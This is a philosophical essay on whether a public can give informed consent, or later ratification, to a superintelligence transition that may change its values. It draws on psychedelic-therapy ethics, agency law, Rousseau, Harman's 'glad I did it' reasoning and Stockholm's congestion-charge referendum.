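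When people delegate decisions, the powers they keep matter more than the number of decisions they hand over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the aims, the rules and who is in charge. On its account, disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. Thirty approvals are therefore much better evidence of consent if the people giving them could still reverse all thirty steps than if they lost that ability at the twelfth. They may not have noticed that the twelfth step was different, since it need not have been larger than the others.

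### Growing into new values on purpose

In the cases discussed so far, people's values changed without their trying to change them. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can also change their values through their own efforts, which she calls aspiration. A student who gets little from classical music may sign up for a course because she suspects that she is missing something. She cannot yet say what, because if she could, she would already value it. She listens, practises and slowly comes to care. Her efforts helped to change her values, although she never simply decided to have new ones.

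*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) describes a dilemma for any account of how a person can change her own values. If her new values are continuous with her old ones, she is only working out what she already cared about. If they are not, it is hard to see how the change could be her own doing. Aspiration is meant to avoid both results, because the aspiring person starts with a partial grasp of the value and works to improve it. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, contrasts this with acting on oneself, as people do when they take a drug to reduce a craving for cigarettes.

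This is the best case for trusting a series of approved steps. It explains why the student's later judgement deserves more weight than her earlier one even though her values have changed, and why she could not have given fully informed consent at the start. A public might aspire in a similar way. For example, a town where AI had taken over most paid work might set out to learn what a good life without jobs is, and its people could drop any arrangements from which they learned nothing.

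But most people who adopt AI are not trying to acquire a value. A woman who lets an assistant manage her diary wants a free hour. If she comes to mind less about running her own affairs after thirty such convenient choices, that change is a side effect. Her approval of each choice would not show whether she had been aspiring. L. A. Paul, in an endorsement on the bookseller's site Schweitzer Online, describes aspiration as a kind of rationality that is "not a matter of decision-making at all". To recognise aspiration, an observer would have to know whether people hoped to learn anything between the votes, and what.

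Callard's account is also hard to use in a dispute because of a condition she sets. In an interview for 18Forty's *How to Change Ourselves and Our Lives*, she says that something counts as aspiration only if what the person is trying to value really is valuable. Music plausibly qualifies. A life in which capable machines look after everyone may or may not, and the earlier and later publics would disagree about that. The later public could say that it had grown into a better way of living, while the earlier public could say that its descendants had merely drifted into it. Both could accept everything Callard says about aspiration.

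## What could informed consent before the change consist of?

People can give valid consent while understanding very little. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, notes that a customer who orders champagne in a nightclub without asking the price still has to pay for it. A drunk gambler who bets his savings on black has agreed to lose them if the ball lands on red. Medicine sets a higher standard because patients give up important rights and know much less than their doctors. Citizens deciding whether to accept superintelligence would also know much less than its builders, so the medical standard is a reasonable starting point.

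### The elements of informed consent

Informed consent in medicine usually has five elements. The patient must be competent to decide, be told the relevant facts, understand them, choose voluntarily, and agree.

Competence is the easiest requirement of informed consent for a public to meet, since the law presumes that adults can make their own decisions. Children and people not yet born cannot, so others have to decide for them. Parents who consent to a child's operation normally go by what is good for the child, but that is a poor guide if the decision would change what the child grows up to regard as good.

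Disclosure is possible but needs somebody trustworthy to do it. A doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest, while a company building superintelligence would profit from a "yes". A public could therefore insist that independent scientists explain how the systems work, what tests have found, who would control them and how far experts disagree. Like doctors, the scientists would have to disclose only what is material, meaning what could matter to the decision. In Jacobs's examples, that includes a risk of infertility but not the exact width of a needle. By this standard, a likely change in people's values is material too. A campaign that promised cures and higher incomes but left out that people might stop caring about self-government would fail to inform the public, even if everything it said was true.

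The public would have more trouble with understanding. If Paul is right, people cannot know beforehand what life after the transition would be like, though they can understand that they might lose control of the systems or that their priorities might shift. Jacobs adds that someone who agrees to a treatment under one description might refuse it under another. A voter might accept a hospital in which "AI handles routine decisions" and reject one in which "doctors can no longer overrule most decisions", without realising that both phrases describe the same hospital.

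One problem for voluntariness is pressure, for instance from a government that says a rival country will build superintelligence anyway. Jacobs notes that two supermarkets control about 70 per cent of Australia's food market. A supplier who accepts a lower price from one of them under threat has not chosen entirely freely, yet the contract is valid. Doctors are not allowed to put patients under that kind of pressure.

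The other problem is that a majority vote does not amount to informed consent from everyone affected. If 70 per cent of voters accept superintelligence, the other 30 per cent will live with it too, but a surgeon may not operate on a whole ward just because most of the patients agreed. Democracies do impose taxes and wars on people who voted against them, so a majority may well have the political authority to decide for everyone.

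### A treatment that may change the patient's values

In psychedelic therapy, clinicians already ask patients to agree to a treatment that may change what they care about. Patients take a drug such as psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, alongside psychotherapy. In a pooled analysis that Jacobs cites, 18 per cent of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5 per cent said for the worse. In a trial for long-term smokers, those who quit often said later that quitting was one of the least important effects of the treatment.

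These people used their new values to judge those same values, so a patient who finds the 18 per cent encouraging is relying on approval that other people gave after their own values had changed.

*Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 89 healthy adults who took 10 or 25 milligrams of psilocybin or a placebo. Twelve weeks later, participants rated how their attitudes had changed, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). The average was just under 0.5 in both psilocybin groups and 0.1 in the placebo group. People who had taken psilocybin reported a greater appreciation of life and more concern for others.

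However, a personality questionnaire that participants filled in before and after the dose showed no difference between psilocybin and the placebo. They rated the change in their values only afterwards, from memory. The effects of psilocybin are hard to disguise, so some participants may have reported the change they expected.

Many ethicists want patients to have more than an ordinary consent form before psychedelic treatment. Caporuscio, Poppe and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry*, reviewed the literature up to June 2025 and found several calls for "enhanced consent". The European Psychiatric Association also calls for it in its policy paper, *Use of psychedelic treatments in psychiatric clinical practice*. For enhanced consent, the bioethicists Smith and Sisti propose that clinicians tell patients they may feel they have lost themselves,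 and may become more spiritual even if they are not spiritual now. Smith and Appelbaum suggest that patients also talk to people who have had the treatment. Jacobs would have clinicians add that the treatment may be one of the most meaningful experiences of patients' lives, that not everyone is glad of it, and that their illness may later seem fairly unimportant.

Jacobs thinks patients who have heard all this usually know enough to authorise the treatment. But he thinks informed consent should also help patients choose what fits their values, which no conversation can do if the treatment may change those values. He concludes that "informed consent" is the wrong name for what these patients give, and that nobody can require doctors to obtain something impossible. Doctors already legitimately treat some patients without informed consent, for instance in emergencies.

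This conclusion would not help builders of superintelligence much. The public today can answer for itself, unlike an unconscious patient, and psychedelic therapists still need each patient's authorisation. If there is no emergency and a person has not given authorisation, her inability to give informed consent is normally a reason to leave her alone.

In *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, Villiger (2024) replies to Jacobs that many patients can give fully informed consent. Like the trans people in McKinnon's argument, a severely depressed patient can choose based on how bad her present life is, and she knows that the treatment works by changing her outlook. She can also consider that 57 per cent of patients in one meta-analysis responded to the treatment, and that only 0.9 per cent of participants at two research centres had negative symptoms after their sessions.

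Villiger doubts that this argument applies to most smokers, who may not find their lives bad enough to want a new outlook. He contrasts the depressed patient with one of Paul's examples, a blind saxophonist who loves the life he has built around sound and is considering surgery that would let him see. Most citizens are probably more like the smoker or the saxophonist. They want particular things from superintelligence, such as cures, and would regard a change in their values as a side effect. They also have no record of how other societies fared after such a transition.

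### Agreeing to an outcome or to a gamble

A public might consent to several different things, and the most familiar is a described outcome. A government could hold a vote on a plan in which AI systems run most of the economy, everyone receives an income and elected parliaments keep final authority. People could later check whether they got what they agreed to. If parliaments lost that authority, the builders would have exceeded their permission, like a surgeon who has consent to remove an appendix and also removes a kidney.

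But nobody can describe the results of the transition fully enough for informed consent. The plan might leave out what later mattered most to people, just as the smokers presumably did not expect quitting to seem unimportant. It could also come true in every detail while people's values changed. For example, parliaments might keep the final say even though few people still cared who sat in them. And if nobody can undo the transition, it helps little to know that the builders lacked permission for the result.

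People can instead consent to a risk of unknown change. Jacobs imagines someone who pays $20 to roll a die and will get a surprise if it shows a one. She doesn't know how many sides the die has or what the surprise is, but the choice is still hers. People who marry also commit themselves to a future they cannot foresee. A public could give this kind of consent now, and it would at least not have to pretend to know what the change will bring.

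But such consent permits almost anything. Someone who has agreed to accept any change cannot object to a particular one, so the builders could never exceed their permission. Even the gambler assumes that nobody has loaded the die. If a company can influence how people's values change, the public needs some assurance that the company is not choosing the result.

### Agreeing to limits on influence

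Psychedelic therapy suggests a way to limit what consent permits. Patients are suggestible while on the drugs, so they need protection. Caporuscio and colleagues found recommendations for clear rules about when a therapist may touch a patient, and for having two therapists of different genders present. Some ethicists also want therapists to be careful about passing on their own beliefs, including about whether there is a spiritual reality.

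This last precaution matters because people's beliefs can change a great deal. *Navigating groundlessness* cites a survey of people who had taken the psychedelic DMT, in which half of those who had been atheists said they no longer were. A patient who starts to believe in God during her treatment has a serious complaint if her therapist suggested the belief while she was under the drug, but may have none otherwise.

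A public could consent to a procedure that leaves the result open but limits how AI systems may change people's values. Some limits would apply to methods. The rules might ban hidden persuasion, for example, and require systems to reveal who instructed them. Other limits would protect particular values, such as people's wish to choose their own government, which systems might be forbidden to weaken even by honest argument.

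Limits on methods, such as a ban on deception, are easier to defend than protections for particular values, because people who have lost interest in self-government can still object to deception. Protecting values is riskier because the earlier public would have to choose which ones, and a society of slave owners would have chosen badly. The public's ability to change the rules is probably the best thing to protect, since without it no later public could correct a bad choice.

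A voter can understand a ban on hidden persuasion without knowing what life with superintelligence is like, so agreeing to the ban is a much better kind of consent than agreeing to a gamble. But somebody has to enforce it, and human inspectors may not be able to tell when a superintelligent system is breaking the rules. The ban also wouldn't cover changes in values that come from living differently.

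### Agreeing to a first stage only

In *Opting*, from the mid-1980s, the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for a kind of big personal decision. Such a decision is likely to transform the people who make it and cannot be undone, and they know both when they decide. The option they rejected also stays with them, and they may measure their lives against it. She suspects that people are badly equipped for these decisions because they make them rarely and so have little experience to draw on.

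Where possible, she recommends breaking the big decision into smaller, reversible ones. A couple can live together before they marry. Someone offered a professorship in a country they have never seen can teach there for a term, then bring their family for a year, before deciding.

A public could follow this advice by agreeing only to a first stage. It might let AI systems run the tax office in one region for five years while keeping enough trained staff to take over again. People would have a fair idea of what they were agreeing to, and they could stop if they disliked the results. Villiger makes a similar point about ordinary psychotherapy, which changes people slowly enough that they can reconsider their consent along the way, whereas a single psychedelic session can change someone before she can reconsider.

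Moving in small steps risks what Ullmann-Margalit calls drifting, in which people know they are making decisions but do not notice that any of them is big. She cites the psychologists Janis and Mann, who observed that people can become locked into a career or a marriage without ever having definitely decided on it. To avoid drifting through a series of approved steps, the public would have to know before each step where the series might lead, and compare its current position with where it began.

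A way back is also useless if people no longer want to take it. Jacobs quotes Saks and Golshan, who compare psychoanalysis to a religious conversion. Beforehand, people may imagine they could go back to how they were, but afterwards they may not want to. In a note to her later paper *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had them. He eventually had a child, became just as boring and was happy. She asks who is to say whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf. A public voting after a trial stage would raise the same question.

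Ullmann-Margalit concedes that people cannot always divide a big decision into steps. Living together is quite like being married, but having today's AI run a tax office is not much like living with superintelligence. The early stages might teach people a good deal about automation and still leave a large step at the end. She also deliberately leaves out decisions that officials make for others, such as going to war. Someone who moves in with a partner can leave if unhappy, but a citizen who dislikes the AI-run tax office cannot leave it on her own.

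### What volunteer communities could teach

Before a whole country tried a first stage, a few towns might volunteer to live with much more AI than their neighbours. Researchers could ask residents beforehand how they rank their values, randomly choose which towns would go first, and compare them with the towns still waiting. People elsewhere could then hear from residents who had lived with the additional AI.

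But volunteers can differ greatly from everyone else. Of the 89 people in the psilocybin trial, 33 had taken the drug before and 56 had a master's degree or a doctorate. The trial excluded anyone with a history of psychiatric disorder. Villiger warns that the good results of psychedelic therapy apply only to patients like those in the trials, treated with similarly close supervision and support. He wants researchers to study what happens as clinics gradually relax these conditions, and he wants clinics to stop relaxing them if the risks outweigh the benefits.

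Towns that volunteered for AI would probably contain many people who already liked it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in ten would volunteer, that 80 per cent of volunteers would be glad afterwards, and that only 40 per cent of everyone else would be. The trial would report 80 per cent approval, but approval in the whole public would be:

0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40 = 44 per cent

Choosing by lot among the volunteering towns would not correct this error, because all of them volunteered. It would help researchers tell what the AI had changed in those towns, but not what it would change elsewhere. Similarly, in Moss's childbirth example, a woman could take the 80 per cent as her own odds only if she knew that she was like the volunteers.

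A town also depends on the world around it. Its residents can move away, and national courts can still protect them. A town could therefore test AI teachers or an AI council, but not a world in which everyone lives with superintelligence. Towns that volunteered to keep AI out might be just as useful, since they would show how people's values develop without it.

### What polls have asked

The Future of Life Institute released a US poll with its *Statement on Superintelligence*. According to Hardin, 64 per cent of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Aguirre, who had complained that no AI developer was asking humanity for its view, said that the institute had asked and that people "think it's unacceptable."

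One poll in one country is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. People who want scientists to agree that superintelligence is safe first may be eager for it once scientists do. thezvi presents the 64 per cent as agreement with the statement, but the press release's finding covers only the statement's condition about safety, not public buy-in. Tegmark went further, saying that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo, which could include people with no opinion.

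The poll is good evidence that many Americans are worried about the dangers and want more regulation, but it does not measure whether people would accept a change in their own values. Pollsters could ask whether people would want a future in which superintelligence is safe and, thirty years from now, most people are content but care much less about governing themselves. Many people would never have considered this question, so their first answers might not be very stable.

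A citizens' assembly would be better suited to such questions. Organisers choose its members by lot and give them time to hear experts, question them and debate before voting. This should improve disclosure and understanding. An assembly could also draft the limits on influence, or decide what a first stage should include and when it should end. But its members would become less like the public they came from as they studied the matter. Their verdict could suggest what others might think after similar study, but it would not be consent on their behalf.

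### Refusing is a choice too

If it is wrong to change people's values without their consent, refusing superintelligence may seem wrong too, since refusal also shapes people. Jacobs describes parents who must choose between treatments for a gravely ill child. The child may die or be permanently disabled, and either outcome will transform the parents, as will declining treatment. Likewise, people who grew up under a long prohibition on superintelligence might come to see it as monstrous partly because it had always been illegal, without anyone having asked whether they wanted to hold that view.

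So no option is neutral, though options can differ in how much and how quickly they change people, and in whether people can later change course. But it isn't obvious that the status quo should be the default, and people often prefer it for poor reasons.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of customers with the reliable supply chose what they already had, and so did 58 per cent of those with the unreliable one. Fewer than 6 per cent of either group chose what the other group had. People before the transition and people after it might likewise favour the arrangements they already have.

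Bostrom and Ord propose testing for this bias by asking people who think that increasing something would be bad whether decreasing it would also be bad. Those who say yes need to explain why the present amount is about right, since most possible amounts are not. Bostrom and Ord apply this test to a safe way of raising human intelligence. Most people who oppose it would also oppose lowering intelligence, so they need a reason to think that today's level is best.

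People can sometimes give a reason for keeping a trait at its current level. Evolution may have set that level well, changing it may cost more than it is worth, or the change may be too risky. Or people may care only about those who will exist anyway, and see no duty to create better-off people or to turn existing people into somebody else. Bostrom and Ord think none of these reasons succeeds against higher intelligence, but they accept that the cost of new clothes, buildings and vehicles could be a good reason not to make everyone four inches taller.

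They also offer a second version, in which a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly make up for it. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone will become cleverer than before unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would put the poison back. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the poison. This version already allows for the costs and risks of the change, because people weigh them when deciding not to restore the poison.

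The first version poses some challenge to people who oppose any further progress in AI but would not give up the AI they have. It poses much less of a challenge to opponents of superintelligence, who can point to the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom and Ord accept that risk as a reason if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. In a footnote, they also say that the test tends to be less decisive about very large changes. The best level of AI might well lie between today's systems and superintelligence.

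The test works badly when the change is to people's values. Suppose a woman would regret it if people came to care less about self-government and more about comfort, and would also regret a large shift the other way. She need not be biased. She is judging both changes by her present values, so her present balance will naturally seem about right to her. Someone who had always ranked comfort higher could find his own balance about right for the same reason. The exceptions are people who wish they had different values, such as a man who would like to care more about strangers than he does.

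A better reason to favour refusal for now is that people could reverse it more easily. They could still build superintelligence later, but might never be able to go back once they had built it. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* applies this kind of argument to the effective altruism movement, which is small and would be hard to shrink again once it had grown.

Suppose, with invented figures, that life now is worth 50, and that life with superintelligence is equally likely to be worth 80 or 20. Building it now has an expected value of 50, the same as staying. Suppose instead that people wait ten years, find out which it would be, and build it only if the answer is 80. Waiting then costs them 5 points, because the benefits come later. The expected value is:

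0.5 × (80 − 5) + 0.5 × 50 = 62.5

Waiting is clearly better on these figures, but only because people learn something. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay is worthwhile only if people expect to decide with better information later or expect the action itself to become more beneficial. Ten years of research could teach people a good deal about safety but would teach them much less about what life with superintelligence is like, and it could not settle whose values should be used to set the 80 and the 20.

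The argument also supports a ban that people can lift more strongly than it supports a permanent one. The longer a permanent ban lasted, the more people's values might adapt to it, and the harder it could become to reconsider. Even a temporary ban is not fully reversible. During a ten-year ban, for example, someone could die of a disease that superintelligence might have cured.

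## Can approval after the change make it legitimate?

Builders who went ahead without informed consent might hope to get permission afterwards, and the law sometimes allows this. Suppose a shop assistant (the agent) orders 500 umbrellas in the name of the owner (the principal), who has told him never to buy stock. She can disown the order or ratify it. If she ratifies it, the law treats it as if she had authorised it from the start.

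### Ratification in the law of agency

DeMott, the law professor who oversaw the American Law Institute's current summary of agency law, sets out in *Ratification* what makes ratification valid. The principal must know all the material facts, must approve a particular act rather than whatever the agent may have done, and must do so without coercion. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for American juries, requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". PolicyRisk's *18 GCA § 20211* reproduces a Guam law that lets people withdraw a ratification they gave with imperfect knowledge of the material facts.

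Accepting money does not always amount to ratification. In a Colorado case that DeMott describes, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the payment. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that protects lawyers' clients. The other driver's insurer argued that taking this money ratified the settlement, but the court would not assume so, because nothing the client had signed indicated it. If people who lost their jobs in the transition accepted an income funded by superintelligence, they too might only be recovering a loss.

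A principal may also ratify an agent's unauthorized act because rejecting it would leave her worse off. Suppose an agent lends out her money without authority and the borrower goes bankrupt. She can treat the loan as valid and claim the money in the bankruptcy, but under American law this does not release the agent from liability to her. A later public might likewise vote to keep superintelligence because hospitals depended on it, without excusing the people who built it.

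If a principal knows what her agent did and silently keeps the benefit, courts may infer that she consents. South African courts do so only when her conduct has no other reasonable interpretation. Under that standard, using AI systems every day would not ratify the transition, since people might have no alternative.

American law also requires the principal to have existed when the agent acted. Under this rule, people born after the transition could not ratify it individually. The public could ratify it only if it counted as one continuing body, as a company does when its shareholders change.

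It is doubtful that the builders would be the public's agents. The American Law Institute reports a case in which the court held that a person cannot ratify the act of someone who neither was her agent nor claimed to be. Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, writes on his blog that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". But someone can act for people's benefit without being their agent or acting in their name, as when a man paints his neighbour's fence as a kindness.

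The law also takes the principal's wishes as given. Owning 500 umbrellas does not change what a shopkeeper cares about, so her approval of the purchase is independent of it. The transition might change what people care about, and then knowing the facts and choosing freely would not be enough to show that their approval was independent of the transition.

### Rousseau's paradox

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a similar difficulty in The Social Contract (1762). He thought laws were legitimate only if citizens accepted them in a free vote. But people who have grown up under bad laws tend to think of their private advantage and will reject laws that demand sacrifices. Living under good laws would eventually make them public-spirited enough to vote for such laws, but they would need that public spirit before the first vote.

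Rousseau's answer is a lawgiver, a wise outsider who drafts the laws but has no power to impose them. Since ordinary people cannot follow the lawgiver's reasoning, he attributes the laws to the gods. Rousseau still insists on a free vote, but people who vote yes because they think the gods command it have hardly given informed consent.

Holding the vote a generation later would solve the problem of ignorance, but it would not show that the laws were good, because a skilful lawgiver could also raise citizens to approve of bad laws. Sparta, which Rousseau admired, trained its boys for war from the age of seven, and its citizens were famously proud of the system.

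### Being glad without having been right

Later approval can mislead even when nobody has trained or deceived the people who give it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing to work on a paper instead of seeing a film because she knew she would be glad the next day. A fourteen-year-old thinking of having a baby could reason the same way, since she would love the child and be glad she had it. Yet Harman thinks the girl clearly should wait.

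Both arguments seem to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she will not be worse informed or a worse judge of value by then, she should prefer it now. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth stays the same. But what people can reasonably prefer changes as they come to love new people. The young mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still be glad to have her child. At fourteen she had no child to love, so she did not have that reason to want to conceive.

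Paul and Sunstein point out that people might be happy with either choice. Harman denies that this would make both choices reasonable. A girl who has a child at fourteen may be glad she did, and she would also be glad to have a different child in her twenties, but having one at fourteen would still be a bad decision. Nor does being gladder of one choice make it the reasonable one. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. She would be far gladder to have the fifth child than to have prudently decided against it, but only because people feel love more strongly than prudence.

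The reasoning about the paper works because finishing it is better, which both makes the choice right and makes Harman glad. She therefore treats future gladness as normally a good reason for a choice, though other facts can defeat it. The reason fails if the gladness would be unreasonable, would be based on misleading evidence, or would come from love for someone or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

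Love and identity would affect almost everyone's judgement after the transition. A man of forty might be unable to imagine himself without his wife, whom he would never have met if superintelligence had been prohibited. His approval of the transition would be reasonable and need not come from adaptation, but it would not show that the transition was right. If he approved because superintelligence had cured his cancer, that would be better evidence, since people today want cures too.

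Harman applies the same reasoning to values. Someone who joins the army reserves may come to prize the toughness and respect for authority that training gives her. Harman thinks foreseeing this is not a good reason to join, though she admits the mistake of treating it as one is less obvious here. It is certainly less obvious if the recruit's new values are better than her old ones, but her approval alone cannot establish that they are.

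People can also be glad something happened to them without choosing it for others. A woman who had her first child at fourteen may treasure that child and still tell her daughter to wait. After the transition, pollsters could ask people whether they would recommend it to a society that had not yet built superintelligence. That would tell us more than asking whether they were glad it happened.

In The View from Here (2013), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that someone whose attachments lead her to affirm her life unconditionally must also affirm whatever that life could not have existed without. Academics may love work that depends on the wealth of an unjust economy, and Wallace thinks this commits them to affirming the injustice too. He does not conclude that the injustice was justified. The young mother can likewise still judge that she decided wrongly, although she can no longer wish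 that she had decided otherwise.

Wallace's view may demand too much consistency. A woman whose grandparents met as refugees can love her life and still wish the war had not happened. Wallace could answer that she does not affirm her life unconditionally, and perhaps few people do. But if he is right, anyone deeply attached to a life that the transition made possible would be committed to affirming the transition too, even if its builders had overridden a clear refusal. People become attached to their lives under almost any history, so this kind of affirmation cannot make the transition legitimate.

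### Later consent to paternalism

Some philosophers have used later consent to justify interfering with people for their own good. Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see that the restriction was wise. In 1977 Rosemary Carter extended the idea to adults, but she excluded consent that the interference itself had produced, for instance by brainwashing.

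That exception does not affect most ordinary parenting. A boy whose parents make him brush his teeth will later be glad that he kept them, and he would have wanted to keep them anyway. But the exception is a serious obstacle for the builders of superintelligence if people approve of the transition only because it gave them new values. Children are also a special case because they cannot yet judge for themselves, whereas the public before the transition consists largely of adults who can.

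John Rawls gave a stronger example in 1971. Two people of sound mind have different religions, and a psychological process would make each sincerely accept the other's beliefs. Rawls held that nobody may put them through it against their will. Nobody could defend both conversions by saying that the new beliefs were better than the old, since each person would end up with the beliefs the other started with.

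### How Stockholm changed its mind

People in Stockholm came to approve of a congestion charge that politicians had forced on them. In 2002 the city's Social Democratic mayor promised no road tolls before the next election. His party then needed the Green party's support to govern nationally, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of a charge. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, used six surveys to follow public opinion before and after the trial.

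The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Drivers paid to cross a ring around the inner city, and traffic across it fell by about 22 per cent. Congestion fell by 30 to 50 per cent. In a referendum that September, 53 per cent of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, which became permanent in 2007.

| Survey | Would vote yes, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|
| 2004, with the trial planned | 43 per cent |
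| 2005, just before it began | 34 per cent |
| April 2006, during the trial | 53 per cent |
| December 2007, after the charge returned | 65 per cent |
| 2010 | 67 per cent |
| 2011 | 68 per cent |

By 2013, support among Stockholm residents was above 70 per cent, according to Corporate Knights.

Eliasson found little evidence that people came to support the charge because they had seen its benefits. Most commentators assumed this explanation, and it would have suited Eliasson, who helped to design the scheme. People's belief that the charge reduced congestion rose only modestly in 2006 and had fallen back to about its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

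Self-interest does not explain the change either. Frequent payers liked the charge less than people without cars did, but support rose in every group, including from 15 to 53 per cent among frequent payers. Before the trial, support had fallen most among people who did not expect to pay.

Familiarity probably explains more. People may resist any change, whether it is the introduction of a charge or its later removal. They also found that life went on much as usual. Surveys in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, found attitudes similar to those in Stockholm before its trial. Living with the charge was the only difference that seemed to explain why Stockholm had become more favourable.

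Eliasson prefers an explanation from social psychology. Most people have no firm view of congestion charges at first, so they borrow one from something that seems similar. During the political fight, the charge looked like a tax or an attack on drivers. After the referendum, every party accepted it, the government set aside the revenue for a new road, and people could see the charge as a dull technical measure. He concedes that no single explanation is conclusive.

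Many people also forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29 per cent of respondents planned to vote yes and said they had become more positive that year. When researchers asked in 2007 about the previous year, only 13 per cent said so. If people lose track of their own opinions this quickly, they could easily misremember after the transition what they had thought of it beforehand.

Eliasson asks whether experts may advise politicians to override public opposition to a policy because voters will support it afterwards. He finds the idea troubling but leaves the question open. He also quotes Karin Brundell-Freij, who asks how to stop planners from treating their ability to shape people's preferences as a mandate to do so.

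### Why it matters that Stockholm could go back

The referendum was still a good way to decide, because people could refuse. Stockholm switched the charge off before the vote, and traffic "almost rebounded" to its earlier level, according to TransportXtra. Voters had lived with the charge and then briefly without it, which is close to Elster's return test. Edinburgh, by contrast, voted before any charge took effect, and a clear majority said no, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*.

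A vote after an irreversible transition would mean much less. Suppose, with invented figures, that people score life with superintelligence at 40 and life before it at 60, but that dismantling the systems behind their food and medicine would cost 30 points. Going back would be worth 60 − 30 = 30, so they would vote to stay in a world they liked less. A vote to stay shows only that, in people's judgement:

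value of the new world > value of the old world − cost of going back

If going back would be damaging enough, people will vote to stay regardless of what they think of the transition. In Stockholm, going back would have lost little beyond the money already spent, so the vote was close to a direct comparison of the two options.

The possibility of a "no" vote also put pressure on the politicians. Opponents of the charge had suggested the referendum because they expected to win it, so the charge's supporters needed the trial to go well. If the builders of a superintelligence could not lose a vote, they would not have this reason to take care.

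Even this vote did not excuse everything that came before it. A driver could vote to keep the charge and still think the mayor should not have broken a promise. Approving one thing does not mean approving everything connected with it, and the same is true of ratification in law.

### Conditions for valid ratification

For later approval to make a change legitimate, people should know what they lost as well as what they gained. Those born after the change would need records of the old world, and preferably conversations with people who remembered it.

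People who judge the transition afterward must also be able to refuse it, meaning that their refusal would change something and have consequences they could bear. Without that option, their approval may still show that they are content, but it cannot give the builders permission.

Approval should not count if the builders produced it by controlling what people hear or come to want, as their AI systems might allow them to do. Approval that a policy wins because it works is harmless. Agency law offers a partial model. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent who wants the principal to consent to a disloyal act must deal fairly with her and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect her judgement.

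Somebody should also set the standards beforehand, or the builders can later choose whichever test they pass. The choice of test was disputed in Stockholm, where several neighbouring municipalities held their own referendums and most of the votes cast across the county opposed the charge. *The Stockholm congestion charges* notes that this total is more negative than opinion in the county as a whole. According to Eliasson, only municipalities where polls showed a majority against the charge held votes. The national parties had promised to follow the city's result, so the dispute over which total to use did not affect the outcome.

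Before a transition, the public could write down what would count as failure, such as losing the power to dismiss its government. The public might be right to reject that standard after the transition, but it would have to do so openly and give its reasons.

Finally, people less exposed to the change should agree, because they have formed fewer attachments to the life it created. Stockholm's congestion charge does poorly on this test, since people in Helsinki and Lyon were no keener on a charge than Stockholm's residents had been before theirs began. Few would call the referendum invalid for that reason. People who can still refuse may reasonably trust their own experience over the opinion of outsiders. Outside agreement matters more when nobody can refuse, because there is then less evidence that people approve for any reason other than attachment.

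| Condition | Stockholm | Industrialisation in Britain | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know what they lost | Mostly: the charge was off when they voted, though many forgot their earlier views | Only the first generations remembered the old life | Only while people who remember are alive, and afterwards through records |
| They can refuse | Yes | Hardly: most workers had no vote, and the country could not easily go back | Probably not, if the transition is irreversible |
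| The party seeking approval did not produce it | Largely: both sides campaigned, and the press was free | Partly: factory owners had influence but could not control opinion | Doubtful, if the builders' systems advise everyone |
| Somebody fixed the standards beforehand | Yes, for whose votes would count | No | Not yet, but people still could |
| Less exposed people agree | Not in Helsinki or Lyon | Partly: other countries copied Britain, often under pressure to compete | Nobody may remain unexposed, unless some communities stay out |

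Industrialisation met few of these conditions, yet hardly anyone calls the modern world illegitimate. One reason may be that nobody decided to industrialise Britain, so there was no single act to authorise. Thousands of people built factories and railways for their own purposes. By contrast, a few companies are deliberately trying to build superintelligence, so people can ask who permitted them.

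### The claim that people will adapt

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman predicts that technology will advance faster and faster and that people will remain "capable of adapting to almost anything". He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects people to find new things to do and "new things to want". He thinks technology will keep pace with these rising expectations, whereas in Elster's example of industrialisation people's wants grew faster than what they had.

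The prediction may well be right, but it weakens any later appeal to people's approval, because people who can adapt to almost anything would approve of bad transitions too. And nobody could adapt to some outcomes, such as human extinction.

To support his optimism, Altman imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago who would look at modern work and think many of us have fake jobs. He hopes that jobs a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us, and has no doubt that they will satisfy the people who do them. But their satisfaction is the kind of approval that needs checking, because they would judge their jobs by values formed in their own world.

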